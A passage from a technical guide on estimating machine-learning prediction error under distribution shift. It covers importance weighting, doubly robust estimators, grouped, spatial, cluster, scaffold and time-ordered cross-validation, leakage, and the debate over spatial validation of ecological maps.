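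$$\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}\Sigma_T\big).$$

When inputs are uncorrelated, the trace reduces to the sum of variance ratios that governs estimation error. With 100 training rows, the two inputs that swapped variances of 1 and 0.01 would give an expected squared error of about $2\sigma^2$ on the target, compared with $1.02\sigma^2$ on the source.

In Xu and Tibshirani's simulations of ordinary least squares under covariate shift, cross-validation's error estimates were off by an average of 77 percent of the actual error, compared with 6 to 7 percent for Xu and Tibshirani's estimates. For the lasso with 50 inputs, the average gap was 48 percent for cross-validation and 6 to 12 percent for their estimates.

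Unlike weighting, the method does not require overlap, but it does need a good model of the outcome. In the $y=x^2$ example, the simulation would generate target outcomes along the fitted straight line. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, it would predict a target RMSE of about 0.125, while the actual figure is 1.161. The method accounts for error from having too little data but not from fitting the wrong kind of model. In simulations of classification with logistic regression, Xu and Tibshirani found that no estimate came close to the true error when the model was misspecified and the covariates shifted.

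They also tested the method on violent crime rates in US states from 1977 to 2014, using a lasso with 42 demographic inputs. The table shows the mean squared difference between estimated and actual error over 200 splits. When they split by state, cross-validation also kept each state's rows in one fold.

| Training and test data | Cross-validation | Xu and Tibshirani's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 0.006 | 0.006 |
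| Random states | 0.57 | 0.42–0.47 |
| Two clusters of dissimilar states | 0.90 | 0.56–0.71 |

Knowing the new states' inputs reduced the discrepancy, but most of it remained. The relation between demographics and crime probably differs between states, and a linear model may not describe it well in any of them.

### Combining weights with predicted errors

A doubly robust estimator uses both weights and a model, but it models the size of the error instead of the outcome. The analyst fits a regression $\hat\mu(x)$ that predicts the squared error at each input, and then computes

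$$\hat R_T=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat\mu(x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w(x_i)\big(e_i^2-\hat\mu(x_i)\big).$$

The first sum averages the predicted errors over the $m$ target inputs. The second uses the $n$ source rows, whose actual errors are known, to correct those predictions. AIPW, which performed best when predicting the benchmark scores of stronger AI models, has the same structure.

The second sum averages zero when the predicted errors are right, whatever the weights are, and it removes any mistake in the predicted errors when the weights are right. The table shows this for model A, whose true target error is 13 and whose true squared errors are 1 on easy rows and 25 on hard ones. The figures for easy rows are always right, and only those for hard rows vary.

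| Predicted error on hard rows | Weight on hard rows | First sum | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 5 (right) | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 25 (right) | 3 (wrong) | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 15 (wrong) | 3 (wrong) | 8 | 3 | 11 |

With both the predicted errors and the weights wrong, the combined estimate is too low by 2. Using either alone would give 8, which is too low by 5. The combined estimate does better because its bias depends on the product of the two mistakes, which is small when both are fairly small.

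*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the approach to selective labels, where past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. For example, a hospital has a blood-test result only if a doctor ordered the test, and a concrete laboratory might test only its doubtful batches. The estimator divides each labelled row's correction by the probability that a row with those inputs has a label, so the correction for a row with a 25 percent chance of a label counts four times. The estimate is biased if the decision to test also depends on something missing from the record, such as how ill a patient looks.

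They tested it on intensive-care records, evaluating a model trained at one hospital on three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In tests with simulated outcomes, where they knew the true error, their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its overall accuracy was among the best, although a method that corrected for only one of the two problems did about as well at some hospitals. In tests with real outcomes, the estimators often disagreed, and nobody could check which was closest because the labels were missing. The theory covers squared error, but all the outcomes in the hospital tests were binary, so those tests don't show how well the estimators work for regression.

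### Choosing among models adapted to the target

Some methods use unlabelled target inputs for training as well as validation. Unsupervised domain adaptation combines them with labelled source rows, usually training a neural network to represent both domains in similar ways. The analyst then has many candidate models but no target labels for comparing them.

Kaichao You and colleagues designed deep embedded validation (DEV) for this situation. It computes the density ratio from each network's learned features instead of the raw inputs, because the domains overlap more in the features. On a large image-classification task that moves from computer-generated pictures to photographs, ordinary source validation chose a model with 66.4 percent accuracy, while density-ratio weights based on a standard pretrained network led to one with only 54.7 percent. DEV chose a model with 72.4 percent accuracy,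 almost equal to the 72.6 percent from choosing with target labels.

However, using features instead of raw inputs adds the assumption that the relation between features and outcome is the same in both domains. This can fail even if the relation between the raw inputs and the outcome is unchanged. A network may make the domains look alike by discarding an input that helps predict the outcome, much as dropping age from the concrete model turns a change in age into a conditional shift.

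Later results for DEV are much weaker. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing a model without target labels, including importance weighting and DEV, on more than 80,000 trained models that diagnose disease from brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. Across 11 pairs of domains, the best available model averaged 84.5 percent accuracy, while the models chosen by the best method for each pair averaged 78.2 percent. The second figure is optimistic because identifying the best method required target labels.

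No method was reliable throughout. Source validation ranked models well for one pair of brain-scan datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.68, but the correlation was only 0.07 for one pair of X-ray datasets. Most methods did even worse when comparing models from different training algorithms. Choosing models by their accuracy on a few labelled target images gave 79.5 percent when the labelled sample was 25 images for brain scans and 5 percent of the validation images for the other types. With a fifth as many labels, it gave 74.8 percent, so a very small labelled sample can be worse than none.

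In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) chose models by agreement. Each of the 13 methods selects one model from every training algorithm, and the analyst averages the selected models' predictions for each target image. The analyst then chooses the model that agrees best with these averaged predictions. Across seven pairs of domains, average accuracy was 80.7 percent with source validation, 80.9 with DEV and 81.5 with the best single method. Choosing by agreement raised it to 84.5 percent, compared with 90.8 for the best available model.

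Agreement could also work for regression, by choosing the model whose predictions are closest to the candidates' average, but these tests cover only classification. This method would favour models that make the same errors as most of the candidates. If most candidates were tree ensembles predicting beyond the training range, their average would be nearly flat there, and a model that correctly followed the trend would score worse.

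*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2025) applies importance weighting and DEV to regression, with neural networks that approximate engineering simulations of hot rolling, sheet-metal forming, electric motors and heat sinks. The source and target domains cover separate ranges of each simulation's main design parameter, so their raw inputs do not overlap and any useful weights must come from learned features. If two designs with different outcomes have the same features, the relation between features and outcomes can change between domains, and the proof that weighting is unbiased no longer applies.

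### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting cannot correct for a conditional shift, such as the one in the air-sensor data. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, every estimator, including the doubly robust one, became more biased as the relation between inputs and outcome changed.

Weighting also cannot make up for missing overlap. When the concrete data are split at 28 days, the true weight of every source row is zero. A classifier may still produce weights that look usable, because the 28-day tests resemble the target more than the 3-day tests do. If the analyst rescales those weights to average 1, the weighted validation error is roughly the model's error at 28 days, which may be far below its error at 90 days. Lawal and colleagues tuned their models on unweighted source data, so their study does not show whether weighting would have helped under soft shift.

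When the source covers only part of the target, weighting can estimate the error only on that part. If the source covers 80 percent of the target, the true weights average 0.8, and rescaling them to average 1 hides the missing 20 percent. Reporting the estimated error for the covered part, and separately the share of target inputs outside it, is safer. Even a small uncovered share can matter. If the mean squared error is 4 on the covered 80 percent and 100 on the rest, the RMSE is 2 on the covered part but 4.8 overall.

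Weighting also does not correct for dependence between rows. If a random split has made the held-out errors too small, as in the turbofan data, weighting changes only how much each error counts.

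## How do grouped, blocked, clustered and time-ordered splits work?

These splits hold out whole groups, regions, clusters or periods instead of single rows, so that the held-out rows are not closely related to the training rows. This can remove the dependence between the two sets that remains after reweighting.

### How leakage makes the validation error too low

Leakage occurs when information about the held-out rows reaches a model during training. In random cross-validation, it usually comes through related rows, such as concrete samples from the same batch. Suppose every batch supplies three samples, and something missing from the data, such as damp sand, makes a whole batch stronger or weaker. The strength of a sample is then

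$$y=f(x)+b+\varepsilon,$$

where $b$ is the deviation shared by the batch, with variance $\tau^2$, and $\varepsilon$ is the sample's own deviation, with variance $\sigma^2$. Assume that both are normally distributed, that the model has learned $f$ exactly, and that each batch has a distinctive recipe. If $m$ other samples from the batch are in the training data, the lowest mean squared error the model can reach on a held-out sample is

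$$\sigma^2+\frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m\tau^2}.$$

The expected squared error for a sample from a new batch is $\sigma^2+\tau^2$. With $\tau=4$ MPa, $\sigma=2$ MPa and both sister samples in training, the RMSE is 2.4 MPa for the familiar batch and 4.5 MPa for a new one. Random folds give an estimate close to 2.4 MPa.

This kind of leakage requires a model flexible enough to fit each batch separately. A random forest can do this, unlike a straight line through a few inputs, so leakage favours flexible models and can make validation error rank the candidate models in the wrong order.

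In an extreme case, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from about 3.88 million records taken one second apart (*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*). Consecutive records are nearly identical, so a random split puts a close neighbour of nearly every test record in the training data. A random forest had an $R^2$ of 0.99 on a random split and −0.36 when trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. For gradient boosting, the figures were 0.98 and −0.10. Penalised linear models did better on the later records than on the random split.

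Some of the forest's sharp drop in accuracy may come from different conditions in the later months rather than from leakage. But those months could still be predicted, as a three-coefficient formula based on the ship's draft and the cube of its speed beat every tuned tree ensemble that used the same speed measurement. Chittamuru and colleagues expect much less leakage in the daily reports that many older ship studies used, because records a day apart are less alike.

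Leakage also affects published benchmarks. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets that researchers use to compare models for tabular data and found leaks in 11. The causes were mistakes in preparing the data, near-duplicate rows and unsuitable splits.

The right way to split depends on what will be new when the model is in use:

| Split | What stays on one side | Use it imitates | What the analyst must choose |
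|---|---|---|---|
| Group | All rows from one patient, machine or batch | A new patient, machine or batch | The level of grouping |
| Spatial block | All rows from one area | A region without measurements | Block size, and the width of any buffer |
| Cluster | Rows with similar inputs | A new kind of input | Inputs, measure of distance, number of clusters |
| Scaffold | Molecules with the same core | A new chemical series | Definition of the core, order of assignment |
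| Time | Rows from one period | Later use | Which date to sort by, where to cut |

### Splitting by group

Grouped cross-validation changes only how the analyst forms the folds:

1. Label every row with its group.
2. Deal whole groups into folds, keeping the folds as equal in size as possible.
3. Run cross-validation on these folds as usual.
4. Average the errors, either over all rows or within each group first.

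Groups are often nested. In hospital data, a row may belong to a visit, a patient and a hospital. Keeping each patient's rows on the same side of the split tests the model on new patients at familiar hospitals, while keeping each hospital's rows on the same side tests it on new hospitals. The analyst should group by the highest level that will be new when the model is used.

*Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) gives the example of a chemistry dataset, which may contain the same compound measured at several temperatures. With random folds, the model mostly interpolates between temperatures for compounds it has already trained on. Keeping all rows with the same chemical formula in the same fold tests its predictions for new compounds. A chemist who only wants predictions for known compounds at unmeasured temperatures does not need this harder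 test.

When groups differ in size, the RMSE can depend on whether rows or groups get equal weight. Suppose one machine supplies 910 rows with a mean squared error of 4, and nine others supply 10 rows each with a mean squared error of 25. The RMSE is 2.4 if every row counts equally and 4.8 if every machine does. The second figure is the better guide to the error on a new machine. *The Materials Simulation Toolkit for Machine Learning (MAST-ML)* (Jacobs, Mayeshiba and colleagues, 2019) describes a software package that plots the RMSE for each held-out group and against group size, which makes such differences easy to see.

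### Spatial blocks and buffers

Nearby places tend to have similar soil, weather and wildlife, so a random split of mapped data leaks in much the same way as a random split of the ship's records. To block the data by area, the analyst:

1. estimates the autocorrelation range, which is the distance beyond which two places are no more alike than any other pair;
2. divides the map into blocks about that wide;
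3. assigns whole blocks to folds;
4. if needed, drops training rows within a buffer distance of the held-out block.

When blocks are only as wide as the range, held-out rows can still be closer than that distance to training rows. Even the centre of a square block is only half a block's width from the nearest edge, and points near the edge may have training rows beside them. A buffer of that width guarantees the separation but can discard a lot of data.

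Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, estimated a range of 422 km for environmental data from Norway and Sweden. A 200-km block with a buffer that wide would cover about 940,000 km², more than their whole study area of 843,000 km². (Some of the buffer would fall in the sea, so a few training rows would remain.)

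They used blocks without such a buffer to predict where a plant, the field gentian, grows. They scored this classification task by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random site with the plant higher than a random site without it. They tried 120 settings for each of four tree-based methods and compared cross-validation scores on data from 2003–2018 with scores on data from 1994–2002. The table gives averages over the four methods, and its last column shows how well cross-validation ranked the settings.

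| Folds | Average gap between the two AUCs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.112 | −0.01 |
| 200-km blocks | 0.072 | 0.04 |
| 422-km blocks | 0.029 | 0.49 |
| 600-km blocks | 0.038 | −0.33 |
| Clusters of similar environments | 0.014 | 0.41 |
| 422-km blocks and four periods | 0.022 | 0.24 |

All the domain-aware folds gave more accurate estimates than random folds, but the evidence about ranking is weaker. Ranking results differed widely between methods, which the averages don't show. Random folds ranked the settings of one gradient-boosting program better than any other scheme did (0.85), but for another, LightGBM, the settings they ranked higher tended to do worse on the test data (−0.47). The study also covers only one species and uses test data from the same region as the training data, so it does not show which block size best predicts error in a new region.

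### Clusters of similar inputs

Many datasets have no label for the families they contain. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018), in *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?*, proposed finding the families with a clustering algorithm and holding out one at a time. Materials datasets often contain many variants of a few parent compounds, and one variant in the training data can serve as a "lookup table" for the rest. Their procedure, leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation, is as follows:

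1. Put all inputs on a common scale.
2. Shuffle the rows and divide them into $k$ clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each row to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats until the clusters settle.
3. Hold out each cluster in turn, fit the model to the others and predict the held-out rows.
4. Repeat for every $k$ from 2 to 10, and report the median and spread of the results.

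They compared a random forest, ridge regression and a nearest-neighbour rule that copies the outcome of the most similar training row. The table shows the median correlation between predicted and actual values, first with random folds and then with clusters.

| Outcome | Random forest | Nearest neighbour | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue strength of steel | 0.99 → 0.24 | 0.96 → 0.05 | 0.98 → −0.41 |
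| Critical temperature of superconductors (log) | 0.87 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.76 → 0.30 |
| Thermoelectric performance (log) | 0.52 → 0.23 | 0.45 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.10 |

With random folds, copying the nearest row did almost as well as the forest, which suggests that a model could score well by finding training rows similar to the test rows. For superconductors, copying the nearest row even did better than the forest when the folds were clustered. These figures are correlations, which a constant error in the predictions does not change, so they do not show how much the RMSE rose.

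The example of YBCO shows that the model had been relying on related compounds in the training data. YBCO belongs to a family of copper-based materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures. The model correctly predicted a high critical temperature for YBCO when the training data included its relatives, but a below-average one when they were left out.

The result can depend heavily on the number of clusters, $k$. Meredig and colleagues simulated data with three tight groups, and the forest's median correlation over all values of $k$ was 0.97. That median hid a sharp drop in performance at $k=3$, the result that mattered for predicting a new group because the clusters matched the real groups. With a larger $k$, the algorithm has to split a real group, so some of its members stay in training while others are held out.

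Uneven cluster sizes can make a model seem worse at extrapolating than it is. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022), in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation*, point out that k-means clusters of materials can differ in size by orders of magnitude. If one cluster contains 90 percent of the rows, holding it out leaves only 10 percent for training, and the model may do badly because it had too little data.

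Their remedy is to transform the inputs before clustering, using a radial basis function, which they write as

$$f(x)=\exp(-\gamma x^2),\qquad \gamma=1.$$

K-means can only separate clusters with straight boundaries, and the transformation can make curved groups separable by such boundaries. The analyst clusters the transformed rows but can still train the model on the original inputs. Of the three transformations that Durdy and colleagues tried, this one evened out the cluster sizes most, and models trained on the resulting folds learned usable patterns more often.

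More evenly sized clusters are not necessarily more meaningful, and the transformation distorts the distances between materials. The clusters also depend on how the data describe each material. Before any transformation, descriptions that listed only the proportions of the elements gave the least even clusters, while Magpie, a set of chemical and physical properties, gave the most even. An analyst can check for the effect of training size by holding out a random set as large as the cluster. If the error is as high as it was for the cluster, the small training set is probably the cause.

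### Molecular scaffolds

Chemists can group molecules by scaffold, the core of rings and the chains that join them, without the side groups. Drug developers often make many variants of one scaffold, so random folds mostly test new variants of scaffolds already in the training data.

In *When Does Conformer Geometry Help?*, Cheng, Jin and Zhang (2026) describe a common procedure for splitting molecules by scaffold, or core structure. They extract each molecule's scaffold with standard software and sort the scaffolds from most to least frequent. They then assign whole scaffolds in that order, first to the training set until it holds 80 percent of the molecules, then to the validation set until it holds 10 percent, and finally to the test set. The test set therefore consists of molecules with rare scaffolds.

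They trained gradient-boosted trees on fingerprints, which list the small groups of atoms in a molecule, and compared this split with a random one. The RMSEs are averages over three seeds.

| Dataset | Outcome | Molecules | RMSE, random split | RMSE, scaffold split | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL | Solubility in water | 1,128 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 38% |
| FreeSolv | Energy released on dissolving in water | 642 | 1.70 | 3.11 | 83% |
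| Lipophilicity | Preference for oil over water | 4,200 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 4% |

The FreeSolv figures are the least certain, since a tenth of that dataset is only 64 molecules. In other runs of the same study, the RMSE with scaffold splits was 2.94 and 3.24, still far above 1.70. The increases may not come from leakage alone, because molecules with rare cores may be harder for any model to predict.

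The small increase for lipophilicity may mean that the relation carries over well to new cores, or that the split did not separate the molecules by much. For example, lengthening the chain between two rings by one atom creates a new scaffold, although the molecule is otherwise the same. Conversely, molecules without rings have no scaffold, so software usually treats them all as one group, however different they are.

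A random split can also understate the value of an improvement. When Cheng and colleagues added information about three-dimensional shape, the RMSE on ESOL fell by 8.5 percent with random splits and 11.9 percent with scaffold splits.

### Splitting by time

If a model will predict future outcomes, the obvious test is to train it on earlier rows and validate it on later ones. A single cut gives only one result, so analysts usually repeat the test. Chittamuru and colleagues used three schemes to tune their fuel models:

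- *Sequential folds.* They cut the record into five consecutive segments and held out each in turn. This leaves near-copies only at the edges of segments, but every fold except the last trains partly on data from after the validation period.
- *Expanding window.* The model trains on everything up to a date and predicts the next stretch, and then the date moves forward. Early folds have very little training data. To make the folds comparable, they started with the first six tenths of the record, added a tenth at a time, and always used the last 20 percent of the window for validation.
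- *Separate blocks.* They cut the record into three periods, and within each one trained on the first 90 percent and validated on the rest. This shows whether results are consistent between seasons, but each model has less than a third of the data.

Whichever scheme they used for tuning, ridge regression had a lower error than both tree ensembles on the final, later test set.

Whether training on later data is legitimate depends on the task. *Beyond IID* (2026) distinguishes predicting *for* the future, such as forecasting next month's sales today, from predicting *in* the future, such as using a model fitted today to estimate the delivery time of an order placed next month from that order's details. A forecast must never use later data, but in the second kind of task, later rows can be acceptable for training during validation as long as they are not near-copies of the held-out ones.

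The choice of date can also bias the split. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) used only trials that had ended. Among trials that started recently, only the short ones had ended, so sorting by start date would have filled the test set with short, small trials. Sorting by completion date made the training and test sets more alike.

### Do time-ordered splits change the ranking of models?

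Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps, including five for regression that cover house prices, temperatures, and cooking, delivery and driving times. They compared random splits with time-ordered splits of the same size, using three of each and 15 seeds. The ranking of the four methods they tested changed with the type of split. On most datasets, gradient boosting had a smaller lead over neural networks when the test data came from a later period. For temperature, a network that looks up similar training rows beat gradient boosting on random splits but not on time-ordered ones. The researchers suggest that old rows become less useful to look up as conditions change.

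The size of the effect varies with the dataset and even with the cut date, so a single cut can give a misleading idea of how much time matters. In *Aeolus* (2025), a classification study of flight delays, random splits raised AUC by an average of 0.057 across seven models. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a classification study of ad clicks, random splits raised AUC by about 0.014 relative to one cut date and by less than 0.001 relative to another.

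These comparisons change the test data. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) instead kept the later test period fixed and changed only how the earlier rows were divided into training and validation sets. Surprisingly, test performance was on average 2.17 percent better with random validation than with time-ordered validation across 11 methods and the eight TabReD datasets (measured by RMSE for regression and AUC for classification).

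They give two reasons. First, time-ordered validation holds out the most recent rows, so the model trains on older ones and is already out of date when the test period begins. Moving the training rows next to the test period, with the validation and test rows unchanged, improved performance by 1.62 percent on average. Second, the validation rows are closer in time to the training rows than the test rows are, so validation favours models that do well only in the short term. Reducing that mismatch improved performance by 0.59 percent.

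Recent data matter much more for some problems than for others. Nearly all of the 1.62 percent came from two datasets. RMSE for house prices fell by 5 to 14 percent, depending on the method, and AUC rose by about 3 percent on a dataset of shopping offers. On the other four regression datasets, RMSE changed by at most 1.2 percent, sometimes for the worse.

Cai and Ye recommend training on the most recent rows and validating on the oldest, with about the same time between training and validation as between training and test. This improved performance by 2.18 percent, almost the same improvement as random validation gave, and the results varied much less between runs, partly because the random results combine three different splits. Their method assumes that conditions change about as much going backwards in time as going forwards. It worked less well when the rows were unevenly spread over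 time, as they were for house prices and shopping offers.

Random validation produced better models mainly because it left recent rows in the training set. That does not show that it estimates future error accurately. An analyst can get much of the same benefit by choosing settings with a time-ordered split and then refitting the model to all the rows, as in ordinary cross-validation. This is harder for neural networks when the validation set is used to determine when to stop training, because refitting to all the rows leaves none for that purpose.

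### Less training data and fewer independent tests

Holding out whole domains can leave much less data for training. Holding out one of ten equal hospitals leaves 90 percent of the rows, but holding out one of two leaves only half. The final model, fitted to all the data, may then be better than its score suggests. Even less data is left when the test rows must be new in two ways. To test predictions for new molecules on new proteins, an analyst might hold out a fifth of each. If the data contain every pair, only 4 percent of the rows have both a new molecule and a new protein, and 64 percent have neither. The remaining 32 percent have one or the other, so they can't be used for training or testing.

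The score is also less certain than the number of rows suggests. Ten thousand rows from five machines give only five tests on a new machine, and one unusual machine can change the average considerably. Using more folds does not help, because the number of machines stays the same.

### Keeping preprocessing inside the training side

A good split can still leak if the analyst prepares the data before dividing it. Selecting inputs is the most dangerous step because it uses the outcomes. Suppose a dataset has 100 rows and 1,000 inputs of pure noise. The strongest correlation between any input and the outcome will typically be about 0.3 by chance. If the analyst picks that input using all 100 rows, the chance correlation is also present in the held-out rows, and cross-validation will make a useless model look informative.

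As with model selection, the remedy is to repeat every step within each set of training folds, including filling in missing values, scaling the inputs, and selecting or combining them. The analyst then applies the fitted steps unchanged to the held-out rows. If a house-price model uses the average price in each neighbourhood as an input, that average must come from the training rows alone, and in a time-ordered split only from sales before the cut.

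Scaling uses no outcomes and usually leaks much less than steps that do, but the leak matters more when whole domains are held out, because an average computed over all hospitals includes information about the one that is supposed to be new. The clustering that forms the folds has to use all the rows, but the model's own scaling should still come from the training clusters only. Any split within the training data, such as one for tuning, also has to keep groups together, or the same leakage will affect the choice of settings.

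## Can a validation split be too hard?

A validation split can be too hard. Holding out whole groups, regions or periods can prevent leakage but overstate the error, because the held-out rows may be farther from the training data than the rows the model will be used on. Suppose a model predicts values across a map, and its error depends only on the distance to the nearest training point. The table compares the distribution of these distances on the map with their distribution in two kinds of validation.

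| Distance to nearest training point | Mean squared error | Share of map | Share of tests, random folds | Share of tests, large blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 km | 16 | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| 10–50 km | 36 | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Over 50 km | 100 | 20% | 0% | 70% |
| **Overall RMSE** | | **6.2** | **4.2** | **9.0** |

Random folds understate the map's error because nearly every held-out point has a close neighbour in the training data. Large blocks overstate it because none of their held-out points are close to a training point, while half of the map is. Both methods correctly measure the error at a given distance from the training data, but the mix of distances in their test points differs from the mix across the map.

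Roberts et al. (2017) recommended blocking for data with spatial and other structure, but warned that it could unintentionally force a model to extrapolate. Open dispute about this risk began three years later, over maps of tropical forest.

### The dispute over forest maps

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) investigated why published maps of forest biomass disagreed despite good validation scores. They averaged inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa over squares one kilometre wide. A random forest predicted each square's biomass from nine satellite measurements of reflected light and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil. Biomass was correlated between places up to about 120 km apart, so for spatial validation they held out clusters of squares up to 150 km across.

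| Method | R² (squared correlation) | RMSE (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Random forest, 44 spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training average | – | 82 |

With spatial clusters, the model's RMSE was only 5.5 percent below that of a constant prediction.

They then held out single squares and removed all training squares within a set radius. Without this buffer, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to almost zero beyond 100 km. A second random forest, given only each square's coordinates, did about as well at every radius. The 36 inputs were also distinctive enough to locate a square to within about 25 km. Ploton and colleagues concluded that the model was using climate and satellite data mainly as a proxy for location and predicting that a square's biomass would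 match its neighbours', which random validation had not revealed. They suspected the same of other maps, including a global map of soil nematodes with a reported R² of 0.86, for which a model based on coordinates alone reached 0.80.

They anticipated the objection that a buffer forces the model to extrapolate. Before using a test square, they removed all training data within 150 km of it and checked that the square's conditions still fell within the range of the remaining data. If they didn't, they picked another square. This check can still miss squares where each value is within range but the combination is unfamiliar.

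In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied that validating a map is meant to find its RMSE over all the cells of the mapped area. They argue that the valid way to estimate this is to draw a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, positive chance of selection, and measure the outcome in the sampled cells. With simple random sampling, the average squared error in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the map. This holds however strongly neighbouring cells resemble each other, because the independence comes from the random draw, not from the distance between points. Some sampled cells should lie close to training points because parts of the map do too.

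They tested the argument on a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon basin, treating an existing biomass map as the truth so that they could calculate the real error of any prediction. They drew 500 training cells on a randomly placed regular grid, at random, or in clusters, then fitted a random forest and compared several estimates of its RMSE with the true value. They repeated this 500 times for each sampling design.

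A separate random sample of 500 cells gave unbiased estimates with little variation. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the regular and random designs but understated the error for the clustered one. Both spatial methods, run with Ploton and colleagues' code, overstated the error in every design. Buffered validation, with an exclusion radius of 350 km, overstated it most.

The size of that radius explains much of the result. With 500 random points in an area this large, a typical cell is only about 28 km from the nearest point, so buffered validation was testing predictions at more than ten times the usual distance. Wadoux and colleagues think this problem cannot be solved, because keeping test points far enough from training points to be independent conflicts with the need to avoid making the model extrapolate.

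Both sides can be right about their own case, because a model that interpolates between nearby plots can map densely sampled areas accurately and still be useless in a region without plots. The African plots lay in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random cross-validation too optimistic in that situation. For the African map, 56.5 is therefore probably too low, and 77.5 may be too high or too low depending on how much of the map lies far from any plot.

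Probability sampling would show whether a validation split is too hard, but it requires sending people to randomly chosen places, which in the Congo basin could be days from a road. Wadoux and colleagues accept that this is not always feasible. They suggest that ordinary cross-validation can still be useful in such cases, although nobody can check how close its estimate is to the true error.

### Folds that match the distances met in use

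Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, argued instead that test points should be as hard to predict as the cells of the map, and need not be independent. One measure of difficulty is the distance to the nearest training point, so the folds should reproduce the distances that occur on the map. They also set out this approach in a 2022 paper with Carles Milà and Jorge Mateu.

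Let $F_{\text{map}}(r)$ be the share of map cells within distance $r$ of a training point, and $F_{\text{CV}}(r)$ the share of held-out points within distance $r$ of the points used to train the model that predicts them. The mismatch is the area between the two curves, known as the Wasserstein distance:

$$W=\int_0^\infty\big|F_{\text{CV}}(r)-F_{\text{map}}(r)\big|\,dr.$$

For two lists of equal length, $W$ is the average absolute difference between entries of the same rank after sorting both lists. If the held-out distances are 1, 2 and 3 km and the map distances are 2, 5 and 11 km, the differences are 1, 3 and 8 km and $W$ is 4 km.

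Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, describe two ways to reduce the mismatch. Nearest-neighbour distance matching holds out one point at a time and drops some of its neighbours from training until the two curves agree. This requires fitting the model once for every point, which is too slow for large datasets. The k-fold version is faster:

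1. Measure the distance from each map cell to its nearest training point.
2. Group the training points into clusters, trying many different numbers of clusters.
3. For each number, merge the clusters into $k$ folds.
4. Calculate $W$ for every candidate set of folds and keep the set with the smallest value.

Many tiny clusters merged at random behave much like random folds, and a few large ones behave like blocks. Where the folds should lie between the two depends on the data. Because the folds can differ greatly in size, Meyer and colleagues advise calculating the error from all held-out predictions together instead of averaging the folds' scores.

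In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reran the Amazon simulation and included this method, which Linnenbrink and Meyer had helped to develop. They used four sampling designs, from easy to hard: points spread at random, a biased sample that left some areas uncovered, tight clusters, and a sample from one region with predictions for another. They repeated each design 100 times and compared the estimated RMSE with the true RMSE.

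Their results agree with much of what each side had said. Random folds estimated the error well for the random sample but tended to understate it as the designs became harder. Spatial blocks greatly overstated the error when the points were spread randomly or almost randomly. In every design but the last, the blocks put held-out points much farther from the training data than the map cells were. The distance-matched folds gave reliable estimates in the first three designs.

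In the last design, every form of cross-validation, including block cross-validation, was too optimistic. The folds could reproduce the distance to the new region fairly well, but not its conditions. The same blocks can therefore be too hard a test for one use of a model and too easy for another.

Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest limiting the claim in such cases. An analyst can measure how far each held-out row's inputs were from the training data during cross-validation and use these distances to set a threshold. The validation error then applies only to map cells within the threshold, which form the "area of applicability". Estimated and true errors agreed better when the team compared them only inside this area. The area was much smaller with random folds than with the other kinds, because the held-out rows had close neighbours in the training data, which made the threshold strict. The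 low error from random folds may be about right, but only for a small part of the map.

### Weighting the tests instead of moving them

Matching distances does not ensure that the tests cover the right kinds of place. A monitoring network might have the right spacing but sit mostly in valleys. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, deal with both problems by separating two steps that other methods combine. They first generate tests that cover a wide range of conditions, and then weight them to match the map. They call this target-weighted cross-validation:

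1. Choose a few descriptors of difficulty, such as the distance to the nearest training point and an input likely to affect the error. Divide each into classes.
2. Hold out a point, remove all training points within a randomly chosen radius, fit the model to the rest, and record the squared error and the descriptors. Repeat many times with different radii.
3. Calculate the share of map cells in each class of each descriptor.
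4. Adjust the weights of the tests until the weighted tests have the same shares.
5. Take the weighted average of the squared errors.

If $m_c$ is the share of map cells in class $c$, the weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and satisfy

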